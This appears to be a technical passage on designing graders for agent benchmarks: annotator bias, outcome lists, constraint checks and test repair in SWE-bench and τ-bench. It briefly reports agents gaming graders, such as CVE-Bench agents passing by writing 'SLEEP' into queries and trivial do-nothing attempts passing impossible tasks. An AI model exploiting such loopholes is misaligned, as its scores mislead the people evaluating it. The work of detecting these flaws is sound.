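Before language-model agents existed, researchers had found direct evidence of models learning from annotators' habits. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (*Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, 2019) studied three datasets of examples written by paid workers. OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA contain multiple-choice questions, and MNLI contains pairs of sentences, labeled by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Geva and colleagues trained BERT-base, a small language model, on each dataset and ran three experiments.

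Geva et al. (2019) first added the writer's ID to every example in three datasets, MNLI, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. Accuracy rose on all three, which shouldn't happen if the writer's identity is irrelevant to the answer, though the gain on CommonsenseQA could be chance (p ≈ 0.12). They then trained the model to identify the five most prolific writers in each dataset from the text alone. Its F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, were between 0.76 and 0.91 for the CommonsenseQA writers, 0.8 for the top OpenBookQA writer, who had written 24% of the examples, and below 0.5 for the MNLI writers.

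In the third experiment, they held out all the examples by a group of five less prolific writers, trained on the rest, and compared accuracy on the held-out examples with accuracy on a random split of the same size. They did this for five groups per dataset.

| Dataset | Writers | Accuracy without ID (%) | Accuracy with ID (%) | Accuracy on new writers, compared with a random split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
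| OpenBookQA | 84 | 52.2 | 56.4 | 12.4 to 23.3 points lower |
| CommonsenseQA | 132 | 53.6 | 55.3 | 9.5 points lower to 6.5 higher |
| MNLI | 380 | 82.9 | 84.5 | 4.6 points lower to 2.5 higher |

Geva and colleagues tested whether new writers had written harder questions. They held out one prolific writer at a time, then moved 10% to 30% of that writer's examples into the training set and removed the same number of other examples. Accuracy on the writer's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, so those examples weren't inherently hard. On MNLI, accuracy barely changed, perhaps because MNLI is much larger and depends less on a few writers.

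Geva and colleagues recommended using different annotators for training and test sets. Much of the later research has instead tried to predict what each annotator would say. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works, describes this as a shift away from treating disagreement as noise around one correct label. Predicting each annotator's answer makes sense for judging offensiveness, where people's views differ for reasons worth preserving, but an incidental bag total doesn't reflect that kind of difference.

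The later work also confirms that models learn about individual annotators. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3 8B on 147,297 judgments of qualities such as politeness and offensiveness. Giving the model an annotator's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions for annotators in the training data, and giving it the annotator's ID improved them much more. Neither improved predictions for annotators who were not in the training data. The demographic details had helped mainly when their combination was unique to one annotator and therefore identified that person.

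### Labels that reflect how the data was collected

Image classifiers are a closer parallel to tasks with several acceptable outcomes. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 categories, although many show things from several categories. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) reports that about 40% of the images in 625 re-labelled categories have more than one valid label.

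Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, tested whether models chose among valid labels at random or had learned which one the dataset would record. They calculated the accuracy of a baseline that picks each valid label with equal probability. This baseline would match the recorded label on 29.9% of images labelled "desktop computer", which usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Two leading models matched it on 71.1%. The best models also beat the baseline overall across the 253 ambiguous categories, and Beyer and colleagues concluded that much of the recent progress on ImageNet came from exploiting biases in its labels.

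Beating random choice is a weak test, however, because people might also call such a picture a desktop computer, in which case the models have learned something sensible. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) asked people to name the main object in 2,156 images that each contained several objects. In 650 of them, most people chose something other than the recorded label, yet models still matched the recorded label far more often than random choice would.

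ImageNet's collection method may explain this. Its builders searched the web for a category, then asked workers only whether each picture contained it. A search for "pickelhaube", a spiked helmet, returns soldiers in uniform, so the label is the helmet even where people see the uniform as the main object. A model can learn this labeling pattern without learning which object people see as the main one.

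### No direct test on trained agents

These models learned by predicting labels rather than by earning reward for completing tasks. No published study appears to show that reinforcement learning with a reward for matching recorded outcomes causes an agent to adopt the annotators' incidental choices on new tasks. This fits Gupta and Joshi's finding that there were no training studies of graders for agentic tasks.

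Some related work trains models with rewards that count several answers as correct. *A²Search* (2025) does so for ambiguous factual questions, and *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) trains a model to list several valid answers at once. Both aim for better or more varied answers, which is different from testing whether a single-answer reward teaches a model the annotator's preferences.

The older experiments do suggest four tests that a developer could run on an agent.

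### Comparing the agent with a second annotator

Tsipras and colleagues' use of human judgments can also be applied to agents. The tester chooses tasks that the agent hasn't trained on, each with an open field, and asks a second person to complete each one without seeing the recorded outcome. Counting only the agent's attempts that end in an acceptable state, the tester measures how often they match the recorded outcome and how often they match the second person's. An agent that only makes popular choices should match both about equally often. If it matches the recorded outcomes more often, it may have learned something about the people who recorded them.

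Leaving out unacceptable attempts matters because training also makes the agent better at the rest of the task, which would raise agreement with both annotators.

Suppose a developer tests an agent on 400 bookings, once each before and after training. Each booking has four acceptable bag totals. These numbers are invented.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable attempts | 200 | 320 |
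| Match both annotators | 34 | 86 |
| Match only the recorded total | 52 | 130 |
| Match only the second annotator | 38 | 42 |
| Match neither | 76 | 62 |

Before training, the agent matches the recorded total in 86 of 200 acceptable attempts (43%) and the second annotator's in 72 (36%), a gap of 7 points. After training, it matches the recorded total in 216 of 320 (67.5%) and the second annotator's in 128 (40%), a gap of 27.5 points. Training widened the gap by 20.5 points. If the attempts are independent, the 95% confidence interval for this increase is about 9 to 32 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

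A developer who saw only the official pass rate would see it rise from 21.5% to 54%. If the agent had kept matching the recorded total in 43% of acceptable attempts, the pass rate would have reached 34.4%. Roughly 13 points of the rise therefore come from completing more bookings acceptably, and about 20 from choosing the annotators' number of bags more often.

A random chooser would have been a misleading baseline. It matches the recorded total 25% of the time, so even the untrained agent, which matches it 43% of the time, would seem to have learned the annotators' choices.

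A second annotator from outside the first annotator's team can reveal habits that the team shares. If both annotators come from the same team and tend to enter 0 bags, an agent with that habit will match both, and the gap will stay small. An outsider may not know the conventions of the business, so the tester should give them the same policy and database as the agent. The tester should also repeat the comparison on just the bookings that the agent completed acceptably both before and after training, in case the extra 120 happen to be ones where annotators usually entered 0.

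### Holding out annotators

Geva and colleagues' third experiment can be used on agents with little change. The developer trains the agent without any tasks from certain annotators, then compares its results on those tasks with its results on a random split of the same size. If it does worse on the held-out annotators' tasks, scoring open and settled fields separately helps to explain why. If the agent matches the new annotators less often only on open fields, it has probably learned individual choices. If it also does worse on settled fields, the new tasks may just be harder, and adding a few of them to the training set would help to check this.

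A version of this check has been part of training with human feedback for years. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) splits its labellers into five groups and trains reward models, which predict which response people will prefer, on four groups at a time. Their accuracy differed by about 3 points between the training groups and the remaining group, and the paper concludes that they generalise well to new labellers from the same pool.

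That conclusion doesn't extend to habits that the whole pool shares. If the booking form starts with 0 in the baggage field and every annotator leaves it there, holding out one annotator won't reveal the habit. The test also requires a record of who produced each outcome, and Xu and Jurgens note that few public datasets include one. For coding tasks, the developer of the original fix can serve as the annotator. If one model generated all the recorded outcomes, the tester needs a second model or a person to produce new ones.

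### Replacing the recorded outcome

A tester can also change the answer key. The quick way is to switch the recorded number of bags from 0 to 3 in tasks where either is acceptable, then rescore the stored attempts. The fall in the pass rate shows how much the score depends on matching one arbitrary value, but not why the agent chose that value, since an agent that follows a common convention would lose points too.

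A developer can test whether an agent has learned the annotator's choices by changing the answer key before training. The developer trains two copies of the same agent on the same bookings, with one key that mostly records 0 bags and another that mostly records 3. Both copies then attempt new bookings that don't specify the number of bags. If the first copy usually books 0 and the second usually books 3, they learned those choices from the reward. Recall and convention can't explain the difference, because both copies started with the same knowledge. The developer needs several runs of each to rule out chance.

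In coding tasks, the tester could change a required name such as `edit_only` to an equally suitable one in both the original fix and the hidden tests. The issue must still not specify the name, or the tester would be measuring only whether the agent follows instructions.

### Comparing checkpoints

Comparing checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model from different points in training, can help identify why an agent favours the annotators' choices. If the preference is just as strong before reinforcement learning as after it, it came from earlier training or from convention. If it grows during reinforcement learning, as in the invented bookings, the reward is a more likely cause.

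Training may make an agent more uniform under any reward, so the single recorded outcome isn't the only possible cause of the agent's preference. An agent that already preferred 0 bags might come to book 0 almost every time even with a grader that accepts every valid total. The developer therefore needs to train another copy for equally long with such a grader. If that copy develops the same preference, the single recorded outcome wasn't responsible.

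Testing each checkpoint on both training tasks and new ones also helps to distinguish a habit from memorised answers, which help only on the training tasks. People outside the company that trained an agent seldom have its earlier checkpoints or training tasks, so they can usually only compare its choices with a second annotator's or rescore its attempts against a changed answer key.

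## Accepting a list of outcomes

A builder who finds an incidental choice in a recorded outcome can stop the grader from requiring it. The simplest way is to store an *outcome set*, an explicit list *L* of end states, and pass any attempt that ends in one of them. If *A* is again the acceptable set, the grader fails no acceptable attempt if *L* contains all of *A*, and passes no unacceptable end state if *L* contains only states in *A*.

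τ-Bench Verified, the corrected benchmark that Cuadron and colleagues released after their audit, does this with a field called `valid_action_paths`. A τ-bench task normally stores the annotator's tool calls in a field called `actions`. Where they judged that several answers were right, Cuadron and colleagues emptied `actions` and put complete alternative sequences in the new field. For the three-passenger rebooking, every sequence starts with the same cancellation and then makes the same booking with 0, 3, 6 or 9 bags. Another booking, for one passenger who pays $128 by gift card and $247 by credit card, accepts 0 or 3.

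A grader can turn such sequences into end states by replaying each one on a fresh copy of the start state, as *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026) describes for a single answer. The grader has to support the new field. An older grader that reads only `actions` would treat the empty list as requiring no changes, so it would fail every correct rebooking and pass an agent that did nothing.

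### Different routes and different outcomes

Sixteen tasks in τ-Bench Verified use `valid_action_paths`, but only five of them accept more than one end state. The other 11 list different routes to the same end state, and a database comparison accepts all of those routes anyway.

In one retail task, the agent returns items from three orders. It can make these returns in six sequences, but the list contains only five. The omission affects only a grader that compares the calls themselves, which would fail an agent for using the missing sequence.

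Many newer benchmarks let agents take different routes to the same result. In *AutomationBench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, an agent that creates a sales lead and updates it five times scores the same as one that updates it once. The workflow benchmark in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) lets agents look things up in any order, recover from failed calls and ask extra questions, but it compares the final database with a single recorded state in each of its 507 cases.

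Some action sequences that lead to the same booking leave different records in the database. In one airline entry, the agent can move a customer to a nonstop flight either directly or by first switching them to another pair of flights. If the database keeps a payment history, the extra switch adds a charge or refund that the direct change doesn't, so the two sequences end in different states. A builder can check for this by replaying every listed sequence and counting the distinct final databases.

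### The checklist's rule

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, formally required the list of accepted outcomes to be complete. Their Agentic Benchmark Checklist draws on 17 benchmarks, earlier fault reports and their own experience building benchmarks. It has three rules for graders that compare states, which they applied to τ-bench, WebArena (tasks on copies of websites) and OSWorld (tasks on a desktop computer).

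| Rule | τ-bench | WebArena | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer includes every state that success can produce | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The grader also checks what should have stayed the same | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| A trivial change, or none, isn't enough to pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The passes in the top row deserve some doubt. Zhu and colleagues passed τ-bench on the grounds that the database after a successful attempt "is unique", but Cuadron and colleagues later found tasks where it isn't. For the other two benchmarks, Zhu and colleagues cite the benchmarks' own papers. They also mark WebArena down for not fully checking whether its tasks were ambiguous, and ambiguous tasks are the ones likely to have valid outcomes missing from their lists. A builder can't establish that a list is complete without auditing the tasks.

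τ-bench failed the bottom rule because 38% of its airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks are impossible on purpose. The correct end state is the unchanged database, so an agent that returns immediately passes them all. This is a reason to be careful about adding "no change" to a list. If a reviewer accepts it because the agent could reasonably have transferred the customer to a human, an agent that never replies will pass too.

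Zhu and colleagues also describe a list with one entry that was too loose. In CVE-Bench, agents attack web applications and pass if they achieve any of several outcomes. The benchmark counted one kind of database attack as successful whenever a `SLEEP` command, which makes the database pause, appeared in the log, even if it had not run. Agents could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query, and this inflated the measured success rate by 32.5 percentage points.

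### Building the list

The builder takes the open fields from the audit, lists every acceptable value for each, forms all the combinations across fields, and removes those that the rules forbid.

A hypothetical booking for three travellers leaves three fields open. Three pairs of flights tie for cheapest, the customer has a credit card and a gift card that would each cover the $600 fare, and the number of bags can be 0, 3, 6 or 9. That makes 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 combinations. One pair is with a partner airline that doesn't take gift cards, which rules out four combinations and leaves 20.

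The builder then runs several agents and reviews the attempts that failed because their outcomes were not on the list. Suppose one agent books two bags, for two of the three travellers. If the reviewer sees nothing wrong with that, then by the same reasoning every total from 0 to 9 is acceptable, and the list grows to 50 outcomes. The published list for the three-passenger rebooking also leaves out totals of 1, 2 and 4, and Cuadron and colleagues give no reason for this.

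A report of which fields differ, like the one from the test runner in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, speeds up this review. Hiding the grader's verdict from the reviewer at first also helps. *AgentProofBench* (2026), which tests graders for web agents, did this when GPT-6 Astra reviewed 195 of its end states. For mathematics, Cai and colleagues tried having a small language model recheck answers that a rule-based grader had rejected. A model can do a first pass on end states too, but a person should approve each addition to the list, because the grader will pass every later attempt that reaches a wrongly listed state.

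Storing the permitted values field by field would take less space, with 15 values instead of 50 end states. But a grader that checked each field separately would accept all 60 combinations, including the ten that pay the partner airline with a gift card. A list can also leave out valid combinations. In the airline task about the second-cheapest flight, two pairs of flights and two bag totals are acceptable, so the list needs four bookings. If it had only one booking for each pair, the grader would fail an agent that combined a listed pair with the other total.

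The number of combinations depends heavily on how finely the database records each field:

| What the invented booking leaves open | Acceptable end states |
|---|---|
| Flights and payment method | 5 |
| Also bags, as a total of 0, 3, 6 or 9 | 20 |
| Also bags, as any total from 0 to 9 | 50 |
| Also bags, as 0 to 3 for each traveller | 320 |
| The same, with the fare split between the cards in whole dollars | 76,992 |

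A computer can easily generate and search even the longest of these lists, so the practical limit is how many entries a person can check. At a minute each, 20 entries take 20 minutes and 320 take over five hours, for a single task. If a list has more than a few dozen entries, the reviewer will probably check the program that generated it instead. That program already contains the rule (for example, that the two payments add up to the fare), so it is simpler to have the grader check the rule directly. For a free-text field, no list can include every valid answer.

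A list of accepted outcomes is also specific to one start state. In one *AgentProofBench* task, the agent assigns a plot of land to someone and should leave the plot's status unchanged. The status is Active in one version of the start state and Dormant in another. If a builder reused the Active version's list for the Dormant version, the agent would have to change the plot's status to Active to pass.

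### Merging equivalent values

Some end states differ only in how the system stores the same information. The grader can convert the agent's end state and every listed one to a standard form before comparing them, so that these variants don't have to be listed separately. Graders of written answers often do this. Gupta and Joshi describe checkers that extract the final answer, normalise it and then apply string rules, numeric tolerances or symbolic comparison. For agents, *CFAgentBench* (2026), a set of construction-finance tasks, records the state of each application before and after the attempt and converts the differences to a standard form for grading.

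Three kinds of difference are usually safe to merge, with some exceptions:

- **Order.** The grader can sort the passengers on a booking before comparing. It shouldn't sort the flights if their order is the itinerary.
- **Formatting.** It can convert dates, phone numbers and percentages to one form. In an analysis that Zhu and colleagues cite, unstated assumptions about the format of answers lowered measured performance by 5.3%. They also point out that if the instruction specifies a format, ignoring it is a real failure.
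- **Generated identifiers.** In one airline task, the customer has to make three separate bookings because each can use only one certificate. If the system numbers bookings in sequence, the six possible orders produce six databases that differ only in which booking has which code.

In that last case, the grader should match the new bookings by their contents, such as the passenger's name, and replace each booking's code with its own placeholder wherever the code appears. If the grader deleted the codes instead, it could miss a refund attached to the wrong booking.

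Outcomes that differ in content need separate entries in the list. One task in BIRD, a benchmark of database queries, is to find details of the country with the smallest population. If two countries tie, one reasonable query returns both and another returns only one. Zhu and colleagues accept either result, but a rule that treated one row as equivalent to two would also pass many wrong answers on other tasks. A rule for merging outcomes affects every task that uses the grader, so the builder should test it on known failures as well as known successes.

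### What an incomplete list teaches

With a single recorded outcome, the agent earns the most by making the annotator's most common choice. To see what a list changes, let *cᵢ* be the share of tasks whose list includes value *i*, and *pᵢ* the share in which the agent picks it. If the agent gets everything else right and can't tell which lists include which values, its expected reward is

*R* = Σ *pᵢcᵢ*.

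This is still a weighted average, so the agent does best by choosing the value that appears on the most lists. If every list includes 0, 3, 6 and 9 bags, the agent earns full reward for any mixture of those four totals and none for 2. The reward no longer favours any one of the four, but it still discourages totals that nobody listed.

Each attempt that ends in an unlisted outcome can also incur a larger penalty as the list grows, although such attempts become rarer. In the earlier group of eight with two passes, each failure got an advantage of −0.58. A lone failure among seven passes gets −2.65, which is a strong signal to avoid that outcome.

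No published study appears to have trained agents with incomplete lists of accepted outcomes. The closest evidence is the arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues, in which models learned to avoid a rejected answer format. Agents could similarly learn to avoid valid outcomes that a list omits.

A list of accepted outcomes can also favor the model whose attempts it was collected from. Suppose two models always complete a booking acceptably, but model A books 0 or 3 bags, while model B books 0 or 2 equally often. If the builder collects outcomes only from A's attempts, the list is {0, 3}, so A scores 100% and B scores 50%. Training B with this grader would make it stop booking 2 bags and behave more like A. Similarly, a list collected from an agent's own attempts before training would favor the agent's existing habits.

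*Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR* (2026) makes the related argument that if a grader rejects more correct answers in one language than in others, training discourages the formatting habits the model uses in that language.

The builder can reduce this problem by collecting outcomes from several developers' models and from people, and by starting with the field list instead of what the agents happened to do. Recording who or what contributed each entry is also worthwhile. When the list changes, all the agents need rescoring, or those tested later will have an advantage.

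### When to stop adding outcomes

The builder can decide when to stop by measuring how often new attempts reach acceptable outcomes that aren't on the list:

1. Freeze the list and choose a tolerable rate of missed outcomes, such as 2%.
2. Run fresh attempts with several agents, at least one of which contributed nothing to the list.
3. Review the failures. Count all the acceptable attempts, *n*, and those that the list missed, *u*.
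4. If *u* is zero, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is about 3/*n*. Stop if this is below the tolerable rate.
5. If *u* is above zero, add the missing outcomes, along with any others that the same reasoning allows, and run a new batch.

To get below 2%, the builder needs about 150 acceptable attempts with no misses. Collecting that many for a single task is rarely worthwhile, but three acceptable attempts on each of 50 tasks would be enough for the set as a whole. That result is an average, so one task could still have a poor list. The tolerable miss rate should depend on how the builder will use the scores. A 2% rate could reverse the order of two agents whose scores are one point apart, but it matters little if they are ten points apart.

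*AgentProofBench* has a suitable sample for this check, with 452 successful and 104 failed end states from ordinary agent runs and at most six from any task. If a grader accepted all 452 successes, its miss rate on similar attempts would probably be below 0.7%. Rerunning the grader on the known failures after adding an entry or a merging rule shows whether the change has let any of them pass.

If several batches in a row produce new outcomes at about the same rate, the acceptable set is probably too large to list, and the builder should switch to checking the properties of each outcome.

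The fresh attempts should come from agents that have never trained with this grader, since an agent that has may already avoid unlisted outcomes.

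## Checking constraints instead of comparing states

When there are too many acceptable end states to list, the grader can test for the properties that make an end state acceptable. A *constraint check* tests for one property that the end state must have, regardless of its other properties. An attempt passes if its end state passes every check for the task.

### Sorting the fields

The builder can start from the field list made during the audit and put every field into one of three groups:

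- *Must hold.* The instruction or a rule fixes the value or limits it, as with the flights and the cabin.
- *Must not change.* The request gives the agent no reason to touch this data, such as the customer's other bookings.
- *Free.* Any value will do, as with the number of bags for a customer who doesn't mind.

Fields in the first two groups need a check, and free fields don't. But many fields are free only up to a limit, and that limit needs a check. For example, a customer may not mind how many bags are on the booking but still object to paying for one, so the check needs to cover bag charges and can ignore the number of bags. If the customer has an unstated preference about a field, that field can't be sorted until the task supplies the preference.

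For the three-passenger rebooking, the checks could look like this:

```
new_ids = ids(after.reservations) - ids(before.reservations)

# Must hold
assert after.reservations[OLD].status == "cancelled"
assert after.reservations[OLD].refund == refund_due(before, OLD)
assert len(new_ids) == 1
trip = the reservation in new_ids
assert trip.flights == REQUESTED_FLIGHTS
assert trip.cabin == "business"
assert same_people(trip.passengers, TRAVELLERS)
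assert trip.insurance == "no"
assert trip.payments == REQUESTED_PAYMENTS
assert after.customer.trips == before.customer.trips + [trip.id]

# Free, within the baggage allowance
assert 0 <= trip.bags <= free_allowance(trip)
assert trip.paid_bags == 0

# Must not change
allowed = {OLD.status, OLD.refund, trip, customer.trips}
for change in differences(before, after):
    assert change in allowed
```

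If each traveller may check three bags free, the constraint check accepts every total from 0 to 9, including 1, 2 and 4, which the published list leaves out. The agent therefore no longer earns more reward for choosing the annotator's number.

The last loop catches unwanted side effects. An agent that makes the right booking but also cancels the customer's holiday in June passes every other check and fails this one. The refund is on the allowed list and also has its own check, because allowing a field to change doesn't check its new value. Without the check on the amount, an agent could refund twice the fare and pass. If paying by gift card lowers a stored balance, the balance has to be on the allowed list too, with a check that it fell by the amount charged.

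### What happens to a field the builder forgot

A comparison of whole states checks every field, so a field the builder overlooked can only cause false negatives. With a list of assertions, the same oversight causes false positives. If the code above had no line for the cabin, an economy booking would pass.

*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) restores some of the strictness. Its 224 tasks run on copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. The grader compares snapshots of the database from before and after the attempt to find which rows the agent added, deleted or altered. Each assertion specifies a type of change, a table, conditions on the fields and an expected count (for example, exactly one added reservation with a business cabin). Any other change fails the attempt, unless it affects only fields that the builder chose to ignore, such as the time of the last update.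 *LegacyWorld* (2026) does much the same with patient records in dental software, accepting only the intended changes to rows or fields.

Under this rule, the grader will be too strict if its builder forgets about existing data, and too lenient if the builder forgets a field inside a new record. The builder should therefore go through every field of each record the agent is supposed to create.

A strict rule about side effects can also bring back the original problem. If opening a message marks it as read, or the system logs each price quote, an agent changes the database just by looking something up, and the grader fails it. The builder can find most of these cases by running several harmless look-ups on the start state and checking which fields change.

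An assertion that was fair under precise wording may also become unfair when the instruction is made vaguer, so someone should reread the assertions after each such edit. In *Agent-Diff*, models wrote each task's instruction and assertions together, and human reviewers then made some instructions vaguer by removing identifiers or adding similar-looking records. In the finished set, 123 of the 224 tasks have medium or high ambiguity.

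A check that a value hasn't changed should read the original value from the start state instead of hard-coding it. In one *AgentProofBench* task, a plot's status starts as Active in one version and Dormant in the other. A DeepSeek model wrote two grading programs for this task. The first hard-coded "Active", so in the Dormant version it failed an agent that correctly left the status alone and passed one that changed it to Active. The second compared the status before and after, and judged all four test outcomes correctly in both versions.

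### AppWorld and Tool-Veritas

AppWorld grades its 750 tasks with constraint checks. The tasks take place in simulated versions of nine everyday applications, including Gmail, Venmo and Amazon, and the agent writes code that calls the applications' functions. According to *ProST* (2025), the grader tests the final database against several hand-written assertions for each task, like unit tests for code. The tasks come from 250 scenarios, and variants of one scenario can in principle share their checks, which would reduce the work of writing them. Such assertions detect a side effect only if one of them covers the data that the agent should have left alone.

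Checks on a database can't show whether the agent explained a refund clearly. For tasks that require both a correct state and good communication, Vaghasiya and colleagues built Tool-Veritas, a benchmark that runs fixed checks, called gates, on the state after each turn. If all the required gates pass, a model may judge the quality of the communication or the wording of a confirmation. The model can't overrule a failed gate, so a fluent reply earns no credit if the agent never made the booking.

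Vaghasiya and colleagues ran six models on 70 tasks each and had experts judge the 420 attempts. The benchmark's result matched the experts' judgment in 401 cases (95.5%). In their audit of four older benchmarks, agreement was between about 69% and 90%, but on different tasks and mostly different models. They measured agreement on their own benchmark and don't say whether the experts had seen its results, so an outside replication would be useful.

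The result is mainly evidence about the gates. Of the 420 attempts, 348 passed the gates and 346 passed overall, so the model judge changed only two verdicts. All 19 disagreements with the experts were false negatives. The experts passed 365 attempts, 17 more than the gates did, so at least 17 of the 19 came from state checks that were too strict. Replacing equality checks with constraints evidently reduces overspecification but doesn't eliminate it.

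These errors also fell unevenly on the models:

| Model | Passed by Tool-Veritas (of 70) | Passed by experts (of 70) |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet-4.6 | 66 | 66 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 62 | 66 |
| GLM-5 | 62 | 64 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 61 | 64 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37 | 41 |

By the experts' count, Sonnet-4.6 and MiniMax-M3 tie, and GPT-4o-mini does as well as GLM-5 and Kimi-K2.6. The ranking of models with similar scores can therefore be misleading even when average agreement is 95.5%.

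### Loosening tests that are too strict

The best evidence on this repair comes from code. Aggarwal and Hu used two model judges to flag 117 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, then checked whether loosening the flagged tests would let failed patches pass. The top 30 submissions supplied 2,186 patches, across 108 of the flagged tasks, that had failed at least one test of the fix but had broken nothing else.

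Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote the tests. It saw the issue, the tests, the original fix and the judges' findings, but none of the agents' patches. Its instructions were to loosen only what the issue leaves open, for example by replacing an exact error message with a check on the type of error. It could also decline. Aggarwal and Hu accepted a rewritten test only if it met three conditions:

1. At least one test of the fix still failed on the unrepaired code.
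2. The original fix passed every test.
3. Patches that had passed the original tests still passed.

The model produced acceptable tests for 93 tasks, changing a median of 11 lines, and declined the other 15. Of the 2,186 patches that had failed, 1,331 (61%) passed the new tests. In one task, the issue was a request to restore the `maxlength` attribute to a login form's HTML. The original test required the stored value to be the integer 255, while the looser test checked for `maxlength="255"` in the rendered page. Twenty-two of the 23 regraded patches passed, including one that stored the text "255" and produced exactly the same page as the original fix.

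Weakening any test lets more patches pass, so the 61% needs a comparison. Aggarwal and Hu repeated the procedure on 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged, using 417 failed patches.

| Tasks | Instructions to the model | Tasks with loosened tests | Failed patches that then passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 108 flagged | Loosen, using the judges' findings; may decline | 93 | 61% |
| 108 flagged | Loosen if needed, without the findings; may decline | 82 | 49% |
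| 79 unflagged | Must loosen one requirement | 76 | 29% |
| 79 unflagged | Loosen if needed, without the findings; may decline | 0 | 0% |

The forced result gives a rough idea of how many patches pass only because the tests are weaker. The gap between 61% and 29% has a 95% confidence interval of 14 to 50 points, which is wide because a few tasks supply many of the patches. Five tasks account for 96 of the 120 patches that passed in the forced condition, and only 8% passed on the other 74 tasks. In four of the five tasks, the patches that Aggarwal and Hu inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the deleted requirement had covered, so the original tests had correctly failed them.

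The 0% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model that left all 79 tasks untouched was also one of the two judges that had cleared them. The result partly repeats its earlier judgment.

### Why passing a looser test isn't proof

The three conditions show that the new tests reject the unrepaired code and accept patches already known to pass, but they don't show that the tests reject a wrong fix.

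The issue in one flagged task is a request for pylint, a program that checks Python code, to stop storing data in `~/.pylint.d` and follow a convention that would put it under `~/.local/share`. The original test requires a cache folder instead, and none of the top 30 submissions passed it. The loosened test accepts any absolute path containing `pylint`, except the old folder and anything directly in the home folder. All 30 patches then passed, including one that used the location named in the issue. But `/tmp/pylint` would also pass, and nothing in the issue supports putting the data there. A tighter repair would have accepted only the folder named in the issue and the one the developer used.

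If every patch that passed the looser tests counted as correct, each of the top 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 of the 500 tasks, with a median of 45, and 28 of them would change rank. Aggarwal and Hu call these gains an upper bound because some of the newly passing patches surely get something wrong that the tests checked before they were loosened. The bound covers only the tasks whose tests the model loosened, so it leaves out any correct patches on the 15 tasks whose tests the model declined to loosen and on overspecified tasks that the judges missed.

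### Tests that pass wrong work

In *SWE-ABS*, other researchers change the same benchmark's tests in the opposite direction, using GPT-5 to write additional tests for all 500 tasks. The method starts with tests for lines that the original fix affects but the official tests never run. A model then writes *mutants*, plausible variations on the original fix that pass the official tests, and three models vote on whether each mutant behaves the same as the fix. If a mutant behaves differently but passes the added tests, the model writes another test to catch it. If a mutant behaves the same but fails, the model loosens the tests that were too strict.

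The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed (19.8%). The leading submission fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, 47 had faulty logic and 35 fixed only part of the problem.

Some of the 19.8% comes from the 53 tasks whose new tests were themselves overspecified. The researchers corrected the tests by hand before counting, but excluding those tasks gives a safer figure of 1,683 rejected patches, or 15.2%.

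Even a legitimate new test can be disputed. One issue calls for changing how Django passes a database password to another program. The original fix converts the password to text first, and 25 patches that skip this step pass the official tests but would crash on a password stored as a number. *SWE-ABS* treats this as a bug that the official tests missed, since the receiving function accepts only text. But the issue may equally have left open whether to convert the password, which would also explain why so many agents didn't.

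*SWE-ABS* lowered the top 30 submissions' scores by 14.6 points on average, while Aggarwal and Hu's looser tests would raise scores by 6.6 to 12 points. These figures can't be added together, because the two lists of submissions are not identical and both changes could affect the same patch. But they show that a score on these tasks can be much too high or much too low, so the builder has to check for both errors.

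Lenient tests are common in training data too. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit of two public sets of coding problems, in which the tests for between 25% and 28.5% of the tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. Lenient tests matter more in training than on a leaderboard, because the wrong solution earns a reward every time the task comes up.

### Validating in both directions

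A builder can test a grader like any other program, by giving it inputs whose correct output is known. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this for 222 tasks from six agent benchmarks. For each task, they assembled the reference solution, valid variants of it, ordinary errors and deliberate attempts to fool the grader, for a total of 4,993 cases.

For the rebooking, a small set of cases could look like this:

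| End state | Right verdict | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded booking, 0 bags | Pass | Whether any correct attempt can pass |
| 4 bags, passengers in another order | Pass | The free fields |
| 10 bags, all marked as free | Fail | The limit on bags |
| Right flights, economy cabin | Fail | A required field |
| New trip booked, old one not cancelled | Fail | Half-finished work |
| The same trip booked twice | Fail | The count of new bookings |
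| Correct booking, another trip also cancelled | Fail | Side effects |
| No action at all | Fail | Trivial attempts |

The full routine then has five steps.

1. Run the recorded outcome and a valid variant for every free field. Include variants from people or agents that had no part in writing the checks. All of them must pass.
2. Take a passing end state, break one requirement at a time, and run the results. Add half-finished work, an agent that does nothing, and attempts to fake success. All of them must fail.
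3. Remove or alter each check in turn and rerun the cases. If no verdict changes, none of the cases exercises that check, and the builder should add one that does.
4. Change the start state so that the right answer changes, and repeat the first two steps. The old right answer must now fail.
5. Keep the cases and rerun them after every edit to the checks.

When the checker's verdict on a test case differs from the label, the builder should reread the instruction before changing anything, since the label may be wrong. Agreement doesn't prove that the checker and the label are right, because the same person may have made the same mistake in both.

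The routine finds real faults. Yin and colleagues started with 267 tasks and dropped 45 because the benchmarks' own graders were defective. Of these, 35 came from Terminal-Bench, where the program that reads test results counted skipped tests as passes.

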